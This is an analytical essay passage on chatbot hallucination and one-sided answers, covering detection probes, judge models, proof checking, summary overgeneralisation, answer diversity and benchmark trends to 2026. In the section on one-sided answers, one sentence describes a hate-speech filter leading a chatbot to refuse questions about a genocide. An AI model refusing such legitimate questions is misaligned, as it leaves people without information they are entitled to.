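The success of probes, like the results of confidence training, counts against the claim by Wachter and colleagues that models have no internal conception of confidence, if "conception" simply means usable information. A weighted sum of activations could not separate most invented details from real ones unless the activations contained information related to the difference. Obeso and colleagues also cite work by Ferrando and co-authors and by Lindsey and co-authors, who found activity patterns that correspond to whether a model has information about a person or thing and that influence whether it answers or declines.

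The evidence does less to refute their other claim, that a model's true answers do not come from a conception of truth. Semantic entropy shows whether a model's answers are stable, but a stable answer can be false. Probes depend on labels that came from outside the model. Obeso and colleagues also found that a probe trained on one model detected hallucinations in another model's text almost as well as in its own model's. If a probe measured only what its own model had failed to learn, it should do much worse on another model's text. Part of the signal is therefore probably a useful judgement about plausibility rather than truth, for example that a precise date in an obscure biography looks invented.

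It is uncertain how well probes detect shared misconceptions. A probe could in principle learn to flag them, since its training labels depend on evidence and not on how consistent the model is. But if a model processes a popular myth in the same way as a well-known fact, the probe can't tell them apart from the model's activations. The labels would also be wrong wherever the web pages used as evidence repeat the myth.

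Whether a model's true answers are "incidental" in Wachter and colleagues' sense depends partly on what developers do with these signals. A base model picks its words by probability, whether or not a probe would flag them. If software withholds the answers that the probe flags, the truth of the remaining answers is partly due to a requirement, though an unreliable one.

### What a detector leaves behind

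A detector's usefulness depends on how many errors there are to begin with. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a detector catches 80% of the wrong answers and mistakenly blocks 5% of the correct ones. Users then see 20 wrong answers and 855 correct ones, so 2.3% of the answers they see are wrong. They also lose 45 good answers. In general, if $e$ is the share of answers that are wrong, $d$ the share of wrong answers caught and $f$ the share of correct answers blocked, the share of errors among the answers shown is

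$$\frac{e(1-d)}{e(1-d)+(1-e)(1-f)} .$$

If 500 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the same detector lets through 100 wrong answers and 475 correct ones, an error rate of 17%. If only 10 are wrong, it lets through 2 but blocks about 50 correct answers to catch the other 8. As models improve, a detector of fixed quality therefore blocks more correct answers for each error it removes.

Longer answers are more likely to trigger false alarms. If an answer contains 20 correct names and dates, and a probe has a 10% chance of wrongly flagging each one, the answer has an 88% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. Blocking every flagged answer would make the chatbot nearly useless for long texts. Highlighting the suspect details is more practical, but the user then has to check them.

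Adding a second detector helps only if it catches errors the first one misses. In the example with 100 wrong answers, a second, independent detector of the same quality would reduce the remaining 20 errors to 4. But if 15 of those 20 are misconceptions that neither detector can recognise, at least 15 will remain.

### Using another model as a judge

A second language model can act as a judge, reading an answer and objecting to it. Developers can use a judge even without access to the first model's activations, and the judge can explain its objection. Chatterjee and colleagues warn that judges can inherit the blind spots of their underlying models and can hallucinate too. A judge that learned the same misconceptions from similar web text will approve of them. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 evaluation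 by Kamoi and co-authors in which models were considerably worse than people at finding errors. Newer judges may do better.

Giving the judge a search engine reduces its dependence on what it has learned. Obeso and colleagues tested their labelling system, which works this way, on Wikipedia passages into which they had inserted 904 errors. It found 729 of them, or 80.6%, but also flagged 15.8% of the details left unchanged. If 10% of the details in a text were wrong, those rates would produce about 81 correct alarms and 142 false ones per 1,000 details. The system is also too slow and expensive to check every conversation, because one sentence can contain many claims that each need several searches.

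Google offers Gemini users a similar check, which looks for web pages that support or contradict an answer. Wachter and colleagues cite Google's warning that the check may present a page as similar to Gemini's statement when the page contradicts it.

### Limits on any automatic detector

Karbasi and colleagues also asked whether a detector could be guaranteed to work. Their mathematical setup has a list of possible worlds, each defined by the statements that are true in it. The detector receives true statements from the actual world one at a time, and can check whether the language model can produce any given statement. It may make mistakes at first, but must eventually settle on the right answer about whether the language model ever outputs a falsehood. They prove that a detector can do this only if the actual world can be identified from the true statements alone, which is impossible for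 most lists of worlds.

A small example shows why. Suppose the true statements are either all whole numbers up to some limit or all whole numbers without limit, and the language model can output any whole number. An adversary shows the detector the number 1 again and again. The limit might be 1, in which case the model hallucinates, so a successful detector must eventually report a hallucination. The adversary then shows 2 until the detector reports another, then 3, and so on forever. The examples eventually include every whole number, so there is no limit and the model never hallucinates, yet the detector has reported a hallucination infinitely often. The researchers' own example of an impossible case, in which each possible set of true statements contains the multiples of one number, is mistaken, because the smallest number in the examples eventually identifies the set.

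Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector can succeed for every list of worlds if it is given falsehoods labelled as false. For example, once somebody has marked 1,001 as false, we know that a model hallucinates if it can output 1,001. They see the result as theoretical support for expert feedback. But their proof assumes that every possible statement eventually arrives with a correct label, which is close to the exhaustive body of truth that Wachter and colleagues say a complete repair would require.

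Neither theorem predicts how often a practical detector will fail. In the theory, the detector must judge the model as a whole, with no time limit, and prompts and partly true statements are left out. Semantic entropy detects many wrong answers without labelled errors, which is consistent with the negative result because nobody claims that it always succeeds. The theorems do explain why a collection of true text, however large, may not be enough to train a reliable detector.

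### Proofs, tests and databases

In some fields, a program can determine whether an answer is correct without estimating how likely it is. Lean, for example, is a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. Its core, called the kernel, checks every step against fixed rules of logic and accepts the proof only if all the steps are valid, whether a mathematician or a language model wrote it.

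Suppose only 1% of a model's attempts at a theorem are valid. If it makes 500 independent attempts, the chance that at least one is valid is $1-0.99^{500}$, or about 99.3%. If the software shows users only proofs that the kernel has accepted, and the kernel works correctly, users will never see the invalid attempts, which only use up computing time.

This is the clearest exception to the argument from design. The rules of logic replace the exhaustive body of truth, and the randomness that Wachter and colleagues would remove is useful because it produces a variety of attempts. Although the model is still a text predictor that learned from unchecked text, a technical fix has eliminated one kind of false output in the strictest sense, that it never occurs.

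However, Lean checks only the formal statement, and someone has to translate the original question into it. Goldbach's unsolved conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If a model writes "odd numbers" in place of "primes", the statement becomes trivial, because any such number is 1 plus an odd number. Lean would correctly accept a proof of this statement, but a chatbot that then claimed to have solved Goldbach's conjecture would be wrong. Formal conventions can cause subtler mistakes. For example, subtracting 3 from 2 in Lean gives 0 if both are natural numbers, which most readers wouldn't expect. Experts can usually check a short statement faster than a long proof, so verification still saves them much of the work. They also have to check that the proof does not rely on an extra, unproved assumption.

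Even a correct formal proof does not cover the prose around it. A manuscript can prove its theorem and still exaggerate the theorem's importance or cite earlier work that does not support the manuscript's claims.

Software tests give weaker assurance because they cover only some of the possible inputs. A program that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year is right for 2023 and 2024 but wrong for 2100. Developers can formally prove that a program meets its specification for all inputs, but the specification may leave out something the user wanted.

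Databases can settle questions about recorded facts, such as a company's registration number or whether a court case exists. As with the citations that Fan and colleagues checked, finding the record does not show that it supports the claim. The system also has to turn the question into a database query, and it can misread what the user meant. "The population of Paris" could mean the population of the city itself, about two million, or of the urban area, more than ten million. If the system queries the area the user didn't mean, the database can return an accurate figure that doesn't answer the question.

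A hospital could turn its dosing guideline into rules that block any answer recommending too much paracetamol. The software would have to apply the lower limit for a patient with liver disease, which it could do only if the user had mentioned the disease or the patient's record included it.

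## One-sided and incomplete answers

Detectors, judges and databases test the statements in an answer, so an answer can pass every test and still be one-sided or incomplete. Wachter and colleagues warn that chatbots may repeat majority accounts of history far more often than minority ones. Guardrails can make this worse. For example, a filter meant to stop hate speech may lead a chatbot to refuse questions about a genocide.

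### Why a fact-checker gives a one-sided answer full marks

Economists have disagreed for decades about whether raising the minimum wage costs jobs. Asked about it, a chatbot could give this one-sided reply:

> The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2019 that a federal minimum wage of $15 an hour would put 1.3 million people out of work. Neumark and Wascher found that fast-food employment in New Jersey fell after the state raised its minimum wage in 1992.

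Both sentences are true. A balanced reply would be longer:

> Economists disagree about the effect, which seems to depend on the size of the increase. After New Jersey's modest rise in 1992, Card and Krueger found no loss of fast-food jobs, while Neumark and Wascher, using payroll records, found a decline. A 2019 study of 138 state increases found that the number of low-wage jobs hardly changed over the next five years. For a much larger rise, to 15 dollars nationwide, the Congressional Budget Office estimated a loss of 1.3 million jobs, with a likely range from about zero to 3.7 million.

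A fact-checker that scores the share of supported claims gives the one-sided reply 100%, because both of its claims are supported. The balanced reply makes about seven claims and can at best match that score. If the checker finds no page that confirms the general remark about the size of the increase, the balanced reply gets about 86%. The reward that Chen and colleagues used in training also gives credit for detail, so it could favour the longer, balanced reply, but it would give just as much credit for seven accurate claims that all pointed to job losses.

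To prefer the balanced reply for the right reason, a scorer needs a list of what a good answer should mention and a weight $w_i$ for the importance of each item $i$. It can then calculate

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{answer}} w_i}{\sum_{i} w_i} .$$

Suppose the list contains the four findings and the range around the official estimate, all with equal weight. The one-sided reply covers 40% of the list and the balanced one covers all of it. Economists may dispute the weights, but the balanced reply scores higher as long as every item has some weight, because it mentions everything in the one-sided reply and more. The weights determine which reply scores higher when each leaves out something the other includes.

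Scoring replies on coverage alone is also flawed, because adding a discredited study to a reply doesn't lower its score. The scorer therefore needs a rule about which views don't deserve a mention.

Existing reference answers may not provide a good list. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of AI search on the discussion site Reddit, cites Zhang and co-authors, who studied summaries of user-written content and found that both the reference summaries and those written by language models can underrepresent perspectives in the source material. A scorer that compares a model's summary with such a reference will reward the model for making the same omissions.

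### Summaries that drop qualifications

Omissions are easier to measure in summaries, because each summary can be checked against the original text. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the originals, 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. They looked for three kinds of broadening: a claim about particular people or a stated number of people becomes a claim about a whole category, a past-tense result is restated in the present tense, or a finding becomes a recommendation.

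One abstract reported that two specific weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. Llama 3.3's output described the drug as an effective and safe treatment option for such patients, but omitted the doses, the 26-week period, the placebo comparison and the lack of effect on body mass index.

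Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of this sort. The table shows how many of the summaries did.

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse in every model tested except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with people who are told not to think of a pink elephant, but they didn't test this. Claude's summaries did not differ significantly from the originals, so not all text predictors have this tendency.

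They also compared the models with medical specialists, who had already summarised the 100 full articles for a professional newsletter. The specialists' conclusions were not significantly broader than those of the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the specialists'. If 20% of the specialists' summaries had such a conclusion, about 55% of the models' would.

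The coding detects broader wording, which isn't always a mistake. One chatbot changed an abstract's past tense to the present, writing that drinking coffee does not significantly increase premature heartbeats, rather than that it did not. Peters and Chin-Yee counted this as an overgeneralisation without judging whether the evidence justified the broader claim. But the wording does affect readers. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked 432 people to rate conclusions such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". Laypeople rated these unqualified statements as more widely applicable and more credible than most scientists did. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek gave even higher ratings than the laypeople.

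Newer models still drop qualifications. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including small versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.5, on 397 one-sentence scientific findings. When the models only had to paraphrase a finding, they changed how certain it sounded in 38% to 64% of cases. When they rewrote it as a newspaper report, the highest rate was 75%. On rewriting tasks, most models raised the certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. The paper cites earlier studies in which media reports exaggerated about 30% of findings, but that figure isn't directly comparable because the models' rates include changes in both directions. A language model judged how certain each version sounded. People agreed poorly with one another on the same task, and the model was closer to their average judgement than a typical individual was.

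*Possible or Definite?* (2026) had three models summarise clinical text for doctors or revise it for patients. Without special instructions, the models kept only 33% to 55% of the clinical items that the test tracked. Some of that loss is legitimate, because a summary has to leave things out.

Instructions to preserve uncertainty reduced the distortion but didn't eliminate it in both *Possible or Definite?* and the study by Belem and colleagues. Results for turning off randomness conflict. Peters and Chin-Yee found that it cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%, but Belem and colleagues found that always picking the most probable token increased distortion. These two studies tested different models and measured different things, so both results may be right, but neither supports a general rule for developers.

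Retrieval can lose qualifications before the model writes anything. Fan and colleagues found that models often cite papers they have not read in full. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) compared one model's reading of different parts of the same papers. In some fields, the model usually rated the main result as stronger from the abstract than from the discussion section. So even a faithful summary of an abstract can overstate the result. A search can also miss most of the evidence. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which three models missed more than 60% of the relevant articles on a topic.

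Models do better when someone specifies what to extract. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), leading models, particularly GPT-5, were indistinguishable from experts on structured questions about single biomedical papers, though they remained weak at criticising methods and spotting contradictions. Open-ended summaries are harder both to write and to score. *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026) found only a small gap between models and experts on standard rating scales, but when the specialists could comment freely, they found serious shortcomings in the clinical relevance and depth of interpretation of the models' summaries. The gap may have narrowed since those summaries were written in early 2025, but the rating scales would be a poor measure of whether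 it has.

### Similar answers from different models

Even if each answer is acceptable by itself, millions of users may receive nearly the same one. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and co-authors asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the responses formed two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". They measured similarity by comparing embeddings. When one model answered the same prompt repeatedly, the average similarity between its responses was above 0.8 in 79% of cases, on a scale where 1 is identical. Responses to unrelated prompts scored only 0.1 to 0.2.

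Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this comparison uses too low a baseline, because any two answers to the same question share a topic, a vocabulary and a format. They therefore measured the similarity between responses to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% of all same-prompt pairs in Jiang and co-authors' data. Some convergence remains, but much less than the original comparison suggested.

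They also relabelled 2,150 of the original responses by content. The river appeared in 90% of them and weaving in only 3%, alongside dozens of rarer images. This is still a narrow range. People's answers may be just as concentrated, since comparing time to a river is a very old habit, but neither study has a usable human comparison to test this. A request for a metaphor also has no correct answer, so the variety of metaphors is only indirect evidence about factual answers.

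Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, studied factual claims directly. They gave 27 models 200 differently worded prompts on each of 155 topics, including nuclear weapons, the Berlin Wall and public figures from 12 countries. Software split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims and grouped those with the same meaning. The researchers then calculated

$$D = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big) ,$$

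where $p_i$ is the share of claims in group $i$. If a model makes ten different claims equally often, $D$ is 10. If one claim makes up 90% of the output and the other nine share the rest, $D$ is only about 1.7.

Diversity rose from one generation of models to the next in every family except Qwen. GPT-5 had the highest average score, at 2,621, but the top 40 Google results for each topic scored 3,110. Retrieval added about 656 to a typical score of 940. Diversity fell with model size, with small models scoring 219 above medium-sized ones and large models 186 below them. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorise more and therefore repeat the same material.

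The exponent in this formula is the semantic entropy that Farquhar and colleagues use to detect guessing. A model that makes up a different birthday each time gets a high diversity score, so some of the small models' advantage could come from errors. The researchers acknowledge that diversity should be considered alongside factual accuracy. The score also pools answers to 200 prompts, so it measures what a population of users might see, not what one user reads.

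In five of eight countries, the models' claims about topics tied to that country matched the English Wikipedia significantly better than the local-language edition, and the reverse never happened. This may be partly because all the prompts were in English. The variety of claims also differed between countries, and retrieval increased it most for those whose search results were already diverse, including the United States.

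Answers can vary more from one another while each is still one-sided. *DeepTRACE* (2025) tested AI search tools on debate questions. Deep research agents, which search many pages and write long reports, gave one-sided answers to between 55% and 95% of these questions. When questions about the same debate leaned in opposite directions, GPT-5's deep research mode supported the side each question favored instead of covering both. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) compared search systems on 11,000 real queries and found that they cited different sources and framed their answers differently. It also found that the models compounded biases in the choice of sources when they wrote their answers.

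### Prompts, sampling and public input

The simplest remedy is to ask the model for a balanced answer. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) uses an instruction saying that one position may be over-represented in the retrieved documents and asking the model to weigh the strongest evidence on each side. But the model had to answer from five documents, and if all five argued that minimum wages destroy jobs, it would have no evidence for the other side.

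Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of their metaphor prompt, such as asking for something that avoids clichés, on 15 models and 12 topics. The strongest rewordings cut the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35% of the responses that a labelling model could classify. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance, and the labelling model failed to classify many more responses.

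Developers can also change how software picks each token. Jiang and co-authors tried min-p sampling, which its inventors claimed increases diversity, but most responses remained very similar. They concluded that the remedy has to come from training. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the inventors' own human ratings show no gain in diversity from min-p, so its failure is weak evidence about other methods. Increasing diversity is also a problem for factual answers, because an unusual date is probably wrong, even though an unusual metaphor may be good.

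Training a model for balance requires a definition of balance. Taylor Sorensen and co-authors offer several in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). In the one closest to Wachter and colleagues' concern, a model presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. In another, the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. Their experiments suggested that standard fine-tuning can move models away from such proportions. The first definition works better for disputed facts, since popular opinion about the minimum wage, for example, is a poor guide to its effects. But somebody still has to decide which answers are reasonable.

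Public input is one way to decide how a chatbot should answer. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and trained a model on the resulting principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) reports that this model showed less bias than a comparison model on a test of social stereotypes and did equally well in language and mathematics. This is encouraging for public participation, but the stereotype test doesn't measure whether factual answers became more complete.

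People may see even a balanced answer as one-sided. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) asked participants why they disliked certain AI answers on political subjects. They cited one-sidedness for 49% of the disliked default chatbot answers and 45% of the disliked balanced answers. These percentages cover only disliked answers, so the balanced answers may have been more popular overall. Some participants objected to false balance, in which an answer treats both sides as equally credible although the evidence favours one.

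### Does repair need an agreed body of truth?

The fourth premise of the argument from design is that a complete repair would need an exhaustive and widely accepted body of truth. This overstates what is needed to repair one-sided and incomplete answers. A scorer can rate the balanced reply about the minimum wage higher without a settled answer on whether minimum wages reduce employment. It needs only a reasonable list of the main findings, and economists who disagree about the effect could agree on much of that list.

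Wachter and colleagues' account of truth supports the same conclusion. They say their definition of careless speech does not depend on any particular theory of truth. Following the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, they tie truth claims to how people establish and test them. A proper debate is free of coercion and deception, its participants have equal standing, and anyone can object or ask for evidence. No single authority has to settle the outcome. A chatbot's answer can fall short of this standard if it leaves out its evidence or a serious disagreement, even if its conclusion is correct.

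An agreed procedure can therefore at least partly replace an agreed body of truth. A panel of economists with opposing views could draw up the list for the minimum wage and revise it when others object. But users ask about millions of subjects, and most have no panel. Developers could train a model on the questions that have one and hope that the skill transfers, but even calibration, which has a simpler target, transferred only partly from one subject to another.

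Because technical measures are incomplete and voluntary, Wachter and colleagues propose that providers of general-purpose models, and of commercial applications built on them, have a legal duty to minimise careless speech. Providers would have to align their systems with ground truth through open, democratic processes and make it a design goal to use plural and representative sources. The duty would apply to how they build their systems, and since it requires them only to minimise careless speech, a single flawed answer need not violate it.

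Existing European law offers little help. Wachter and colleagues found few explicit duties to tell the truth, and those mostly apply to particular sectors, professions or state institutions. They also examined the AI Act, the Digital Services Act, product liability law and a proposed directive on AI liability, which the European Commission has since withdrawn. They think the most promising route is a judgment by Germany's Federal Court of Justice that held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions. That precedent suits false statements about people better than one-sided answers, because a person whom a search engine links to a crime can identify the harm and sue, while a slanted account of the minimum wage has no particular victim.

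One objection to the duty is that many questions have settled answers. The year of Kennedy's assassination doesn't call for several perspectives, and a company that feared being called one-sided might give discredited claims about vaccines equal space. Wachter and colleagues partly anticipate this objection by treating one-sidedness as a defect especially on subjects with a well-established plurality of views. Applying the duty would still require a way to distinguish these subjects from those where only a fringe dissents.

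Others may reply that balance is an ordinary engineering target, because developers can specify and measure it. The coverage score shows how this could work, and Peters and Chin-Yee have done something similar for summaries. In *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, Spitale and Germani (2026) propose a more modest target, which is that AI tools for scientific literature should report how much information they removed and whether the reader can recover it. This standard doesn't require agreement on what is important. A short answer could meet it by linking to the studies it left out, although readers who don't follow the links would be no better informed.

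The most serious objection is that nobody can avoid the defect, because every answer leaves something out. If "eliminated" means that no answer is ever incomplete, technical fixes will certainly fail, but so will textbooks, encyclopedias and professors. Any design would fail a standard that broad, so the failure can't support a claim about text prediction in particular. Comparing models with careful experts avoids this problem. The specialists in Peters and Chin-Yee's study also had to shorten the articles, and they broadened the conclusions far less often than the chatbots did.

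## Predictions that engineering will remove the problem, checked against measurements

The best-known forecasts about fixing chatbots concern only hallucinations, or false statements. Careless speech also includes unbalanced and incomplete answers, so these forecasts would cover only part of the problem even if they came true. In some forecasts false statements become rarer, and in others they disappear.

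### What people predicted

In June 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, took questions at a university in Delhi. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying that the hallucination problem would get to "a much, much better place" in "a year and a half, two years". *“We Will Fix the Hallucination Problem,” Says Sam Altman* (Basheer, 2023) quotes him as saying that OpenAI "will fix the hallucination problem" in perhaps a year or two. Altman predicts a lower rate of hallucination in Fortune's version and elimination in Basheer's, but the deadline in both is about mid-2025.

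The same month Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the start-up Inflection AI, wrote on Twitter that hallucinations would be largely eliminated by 2025. He was more cautious at Davos in January 2024, where he called the models "inherently probabilistic" and said he thought of hallucination more as creativity, according to a transcript from the World Economic Forum (2024). In *Agents of action*, he expected "enormous progress in reducing hallucinations" in 2025, a much weaker claim than his first. He also thought models would need two more generations before they could act consistently, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's CEO of AI Mustafa Suleyman predicts GPT-6 needed*, but that forecast was about software carrying out tasks, not about getting facts right.

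Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in March 2024 that hallucinations were solvable if a model looked up every answer before giving it. That November, he said that answers people could largely trust were several years away. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, he said in 2026 that language models no longer hallucinate. In Fortune's *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year* (2024), a former Google researcher set a deadline that passed in April 2025.

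In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said he suspected that models hallucinate less than people do, but in more surprising ways, which is a comparison rather than a forecast. Later that year OpenAI said that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain. This is a claim about what is possible, and it has no date. Altman had already described the drawback in 2023, when he said in ITPro's *OpenAI's Sam Altman* that developers could make a model speak only when it is certain, but it would lose "the magic that people like so much".

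The sceptics say that better engineering of the same kind of system will not be enough. Yann LeCun, who popularised the argument about compounding errors, said in 2023 that the problem was not fixable without a major redesign. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects the problem to last until developers combine neural networks with explicit, symbolic knowledge. Neither position rules out a steep fall in error rates, and neither gives a date by which it could be tested.

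### How AA-Omniscience counts errors

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has run the same factual test on new models since November 2025. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in law, health, software, business, science and the humanities. A typical question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer is 24.8, so a reply of "25" is partly right and "28.0" is wrong.

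The models have no search engine, and their instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. Another model grades the answers. If $c$ answers are correct, $p$ partly correct and $i$ incorrect, and the model declines $a$ questions, its net score is

$$100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a} .$$

A wrong answer subtracts as many points as a right one adds, so the confidence target is 50%, as in the *TruthRL* experiments. A model that declines every question scores 0, which would have ranked fourth among the 36 models tested at the launch.

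Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", and many readers will misunderstand it:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a} .$$

The hallucination rate's denominator leaves out questions the model answered correctly. If a model gets 90 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, its rate is 100% because it never declined to answer. A model that gets 10 right and 9 wrong and declines 81 has a rate of 10%, though it gives almost as many false answers and only a ninth as many correct ones. Artificial Analysis reported that in August 2026 the lowest rate on the leaderboard, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model. The rate measures how well a model declines to answer when it doesn't know, and has to be read together with accuracy.

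### The trend to late 2026

When Artificial Analysis launched its AA-Omniscience benchmark, only three models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, reached 4.8. Within days Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By August 2026 the top score was 43. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads the current edition, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 54, even though Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

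The table converts the published scores into results per 100 questions. Much of it is calculated from accuracy, net score and hallucination rate. Some rows do not add up to exactly 100 because of rounding. The last column leaves out partly correct answers.

| Model and date | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Hallucination rate | Wrong share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
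| GPT-5, November 2025 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% | 56% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus, November 2025 | 36 | 31 | 33 | 49% | 46% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 53 | 41 | 6 | 88% | 44% |
| Claude Fable 5, August 2026 | 65 | 22 | 13 | 63% | 25% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, v1.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, v1.1 | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 7% |

In about a year, the share of wrong answers fell substantially, from around half to 7% for the best model here, on questions chosen for their difficulty and answered without search.

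Most of the improvement between the two Gemini models came from declining to answer instead of guessing. Carbon gives only slightly more right answers than Gemini 3 Pro did, but about 36 fewer wrong ones. This is the strongest evidence so far for Kalai and colleagues' view that abstention can remove most false answers. Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Carbon, but still guesses most of the time when it lacks the answer.

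Memorised test questions don't seem to explain the gains. Artificial Analysis publishes some of its questions and keeps others private, and across 86 models the scores on the two sets differed by an average of 0.2 points.

Artificial Analysis's leaderboard gives Gemini 4 Carbon a hallucination rate of 11%, but Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, attributes the 4.2% figure to the same company. The leaderboard gives 4% to Gemini 4 Argon, an earlier Google model, so Voss may have reported Argon's rate as Carbon's. Carbon answers between 4.3% and 4.8% of all questions incorrectly, depending on rounding, but that is a different measure from the hallucination rate. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) also calls Carbon the least likely to hallucinate in its headline, although Argon's rate is lower.

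Argon has a low rate, but it left roughly half the questions unanswered or only partly answered. Out of 100 questions, it got about 2 wrong and can have answered at most about 48 correctly, because it isn't among the top three on net score.

Leaderboards have also begun to reward this behaviour. Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into an overall ranking, and its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucinations 5%. Under these weights, a model with 60% accuracy and a 10% hallucination rate improves its score by guessing only if the guess has more than about a 59% chance of being right. A year earlier, Kalai and colleagues had found almost no influential benchmark with such an incentive.

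### Results on more ordinary questions

OpenAI tested GPT-5 on prompts typical of ChatGPT's traffic, with web search switched on, and reported the results in the system card released with the model in August 2025. An automatic grader found at least one major factual error in 4.8% of responses from the reasoning version of GPT-5, compared with 22% for its predecessor, o3. OpenAI was evaluating its own product, but its test resembles everyday use more closely than AA-Omniscience does.

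Google's claims for its latest models are harder to assess. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reports that Google's model card for Argon still lists hallucinations among the general limitations of such models. He accepts that hallucinations are down, but complains that Google compared Argon with different older models on different measures so that Argon always came out ahead. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity* mentions that Google reports progress for Carbon on a test of "unsupported claims". Anthropic's recent system cards count right, wrong and declined answers separately, which makes them easier to compare with AA-Omniscience.

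In 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact published *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, an independent test of leading chatbots. The charity's staff asked the chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks and judged the answers by hand for accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and balance on civic questions. These criteria cover most of the defects of careless speech.

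Full Fact describes the results as mixed. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions, but several gave a single rule for the whole United Kingdom when its four nations have different rules. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* names the chatbots as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok and gives examples of their errors. On 15 September DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Some answers said asylum seekers receive £8.86 a week, although the government had raised the rate to £9.95 in June 2025.

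Gemini made a subtler mistake about migrants arriving in small boats. When asked on 4 August for the total in the first half of the year, it subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from the 14,526 reported up to 1 August. The arithmetic is correct, but the result of 12,210 wrongly includes the arrivals on 1 August. A reader would have to redo the calculation to notice. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, said that the answers often lacked context or good sources, and that they sounded equally confident whether they were right or out of date.

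Twenty-two questions are too few to give a general error rate. In another Full Fact trial, reporters asked chatbots about claims they were about to fact-check. Full Fact counted 39 major errors in five months, several of them about AI-generated images that chatbots mistook for real photographs. This trial doesn't give a general error rate either, because the reporters picked claims that were already misleading people. It shows how chatbots handle rumours rather than ordinary questions.

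### Why the figures disagree

Published error rates range from a few per cent to 90%. They can all be accurate, because they measure different things.

| Measurement | Search | What counts as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, typical ChatGPT prompts | On | An answer with a major factual error | 4.8% |
| GPT-5, SimpleQA | On | A short answer that is not correct | 4.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, AA-Omniscience | Off | A wrong answer, out of all questions not answered correctly | 11% |
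| Claude Opus 4.5, Fan and colleagues | On | A claim without a sound source, or code that uses something non-existent | 30.2% |
| Four chatbots, election questions | Not stated | An answer with a factual error | 36% |
| Four chatbots, election questions | Not stated | An answer with an error, bias or a poor source | 90% |

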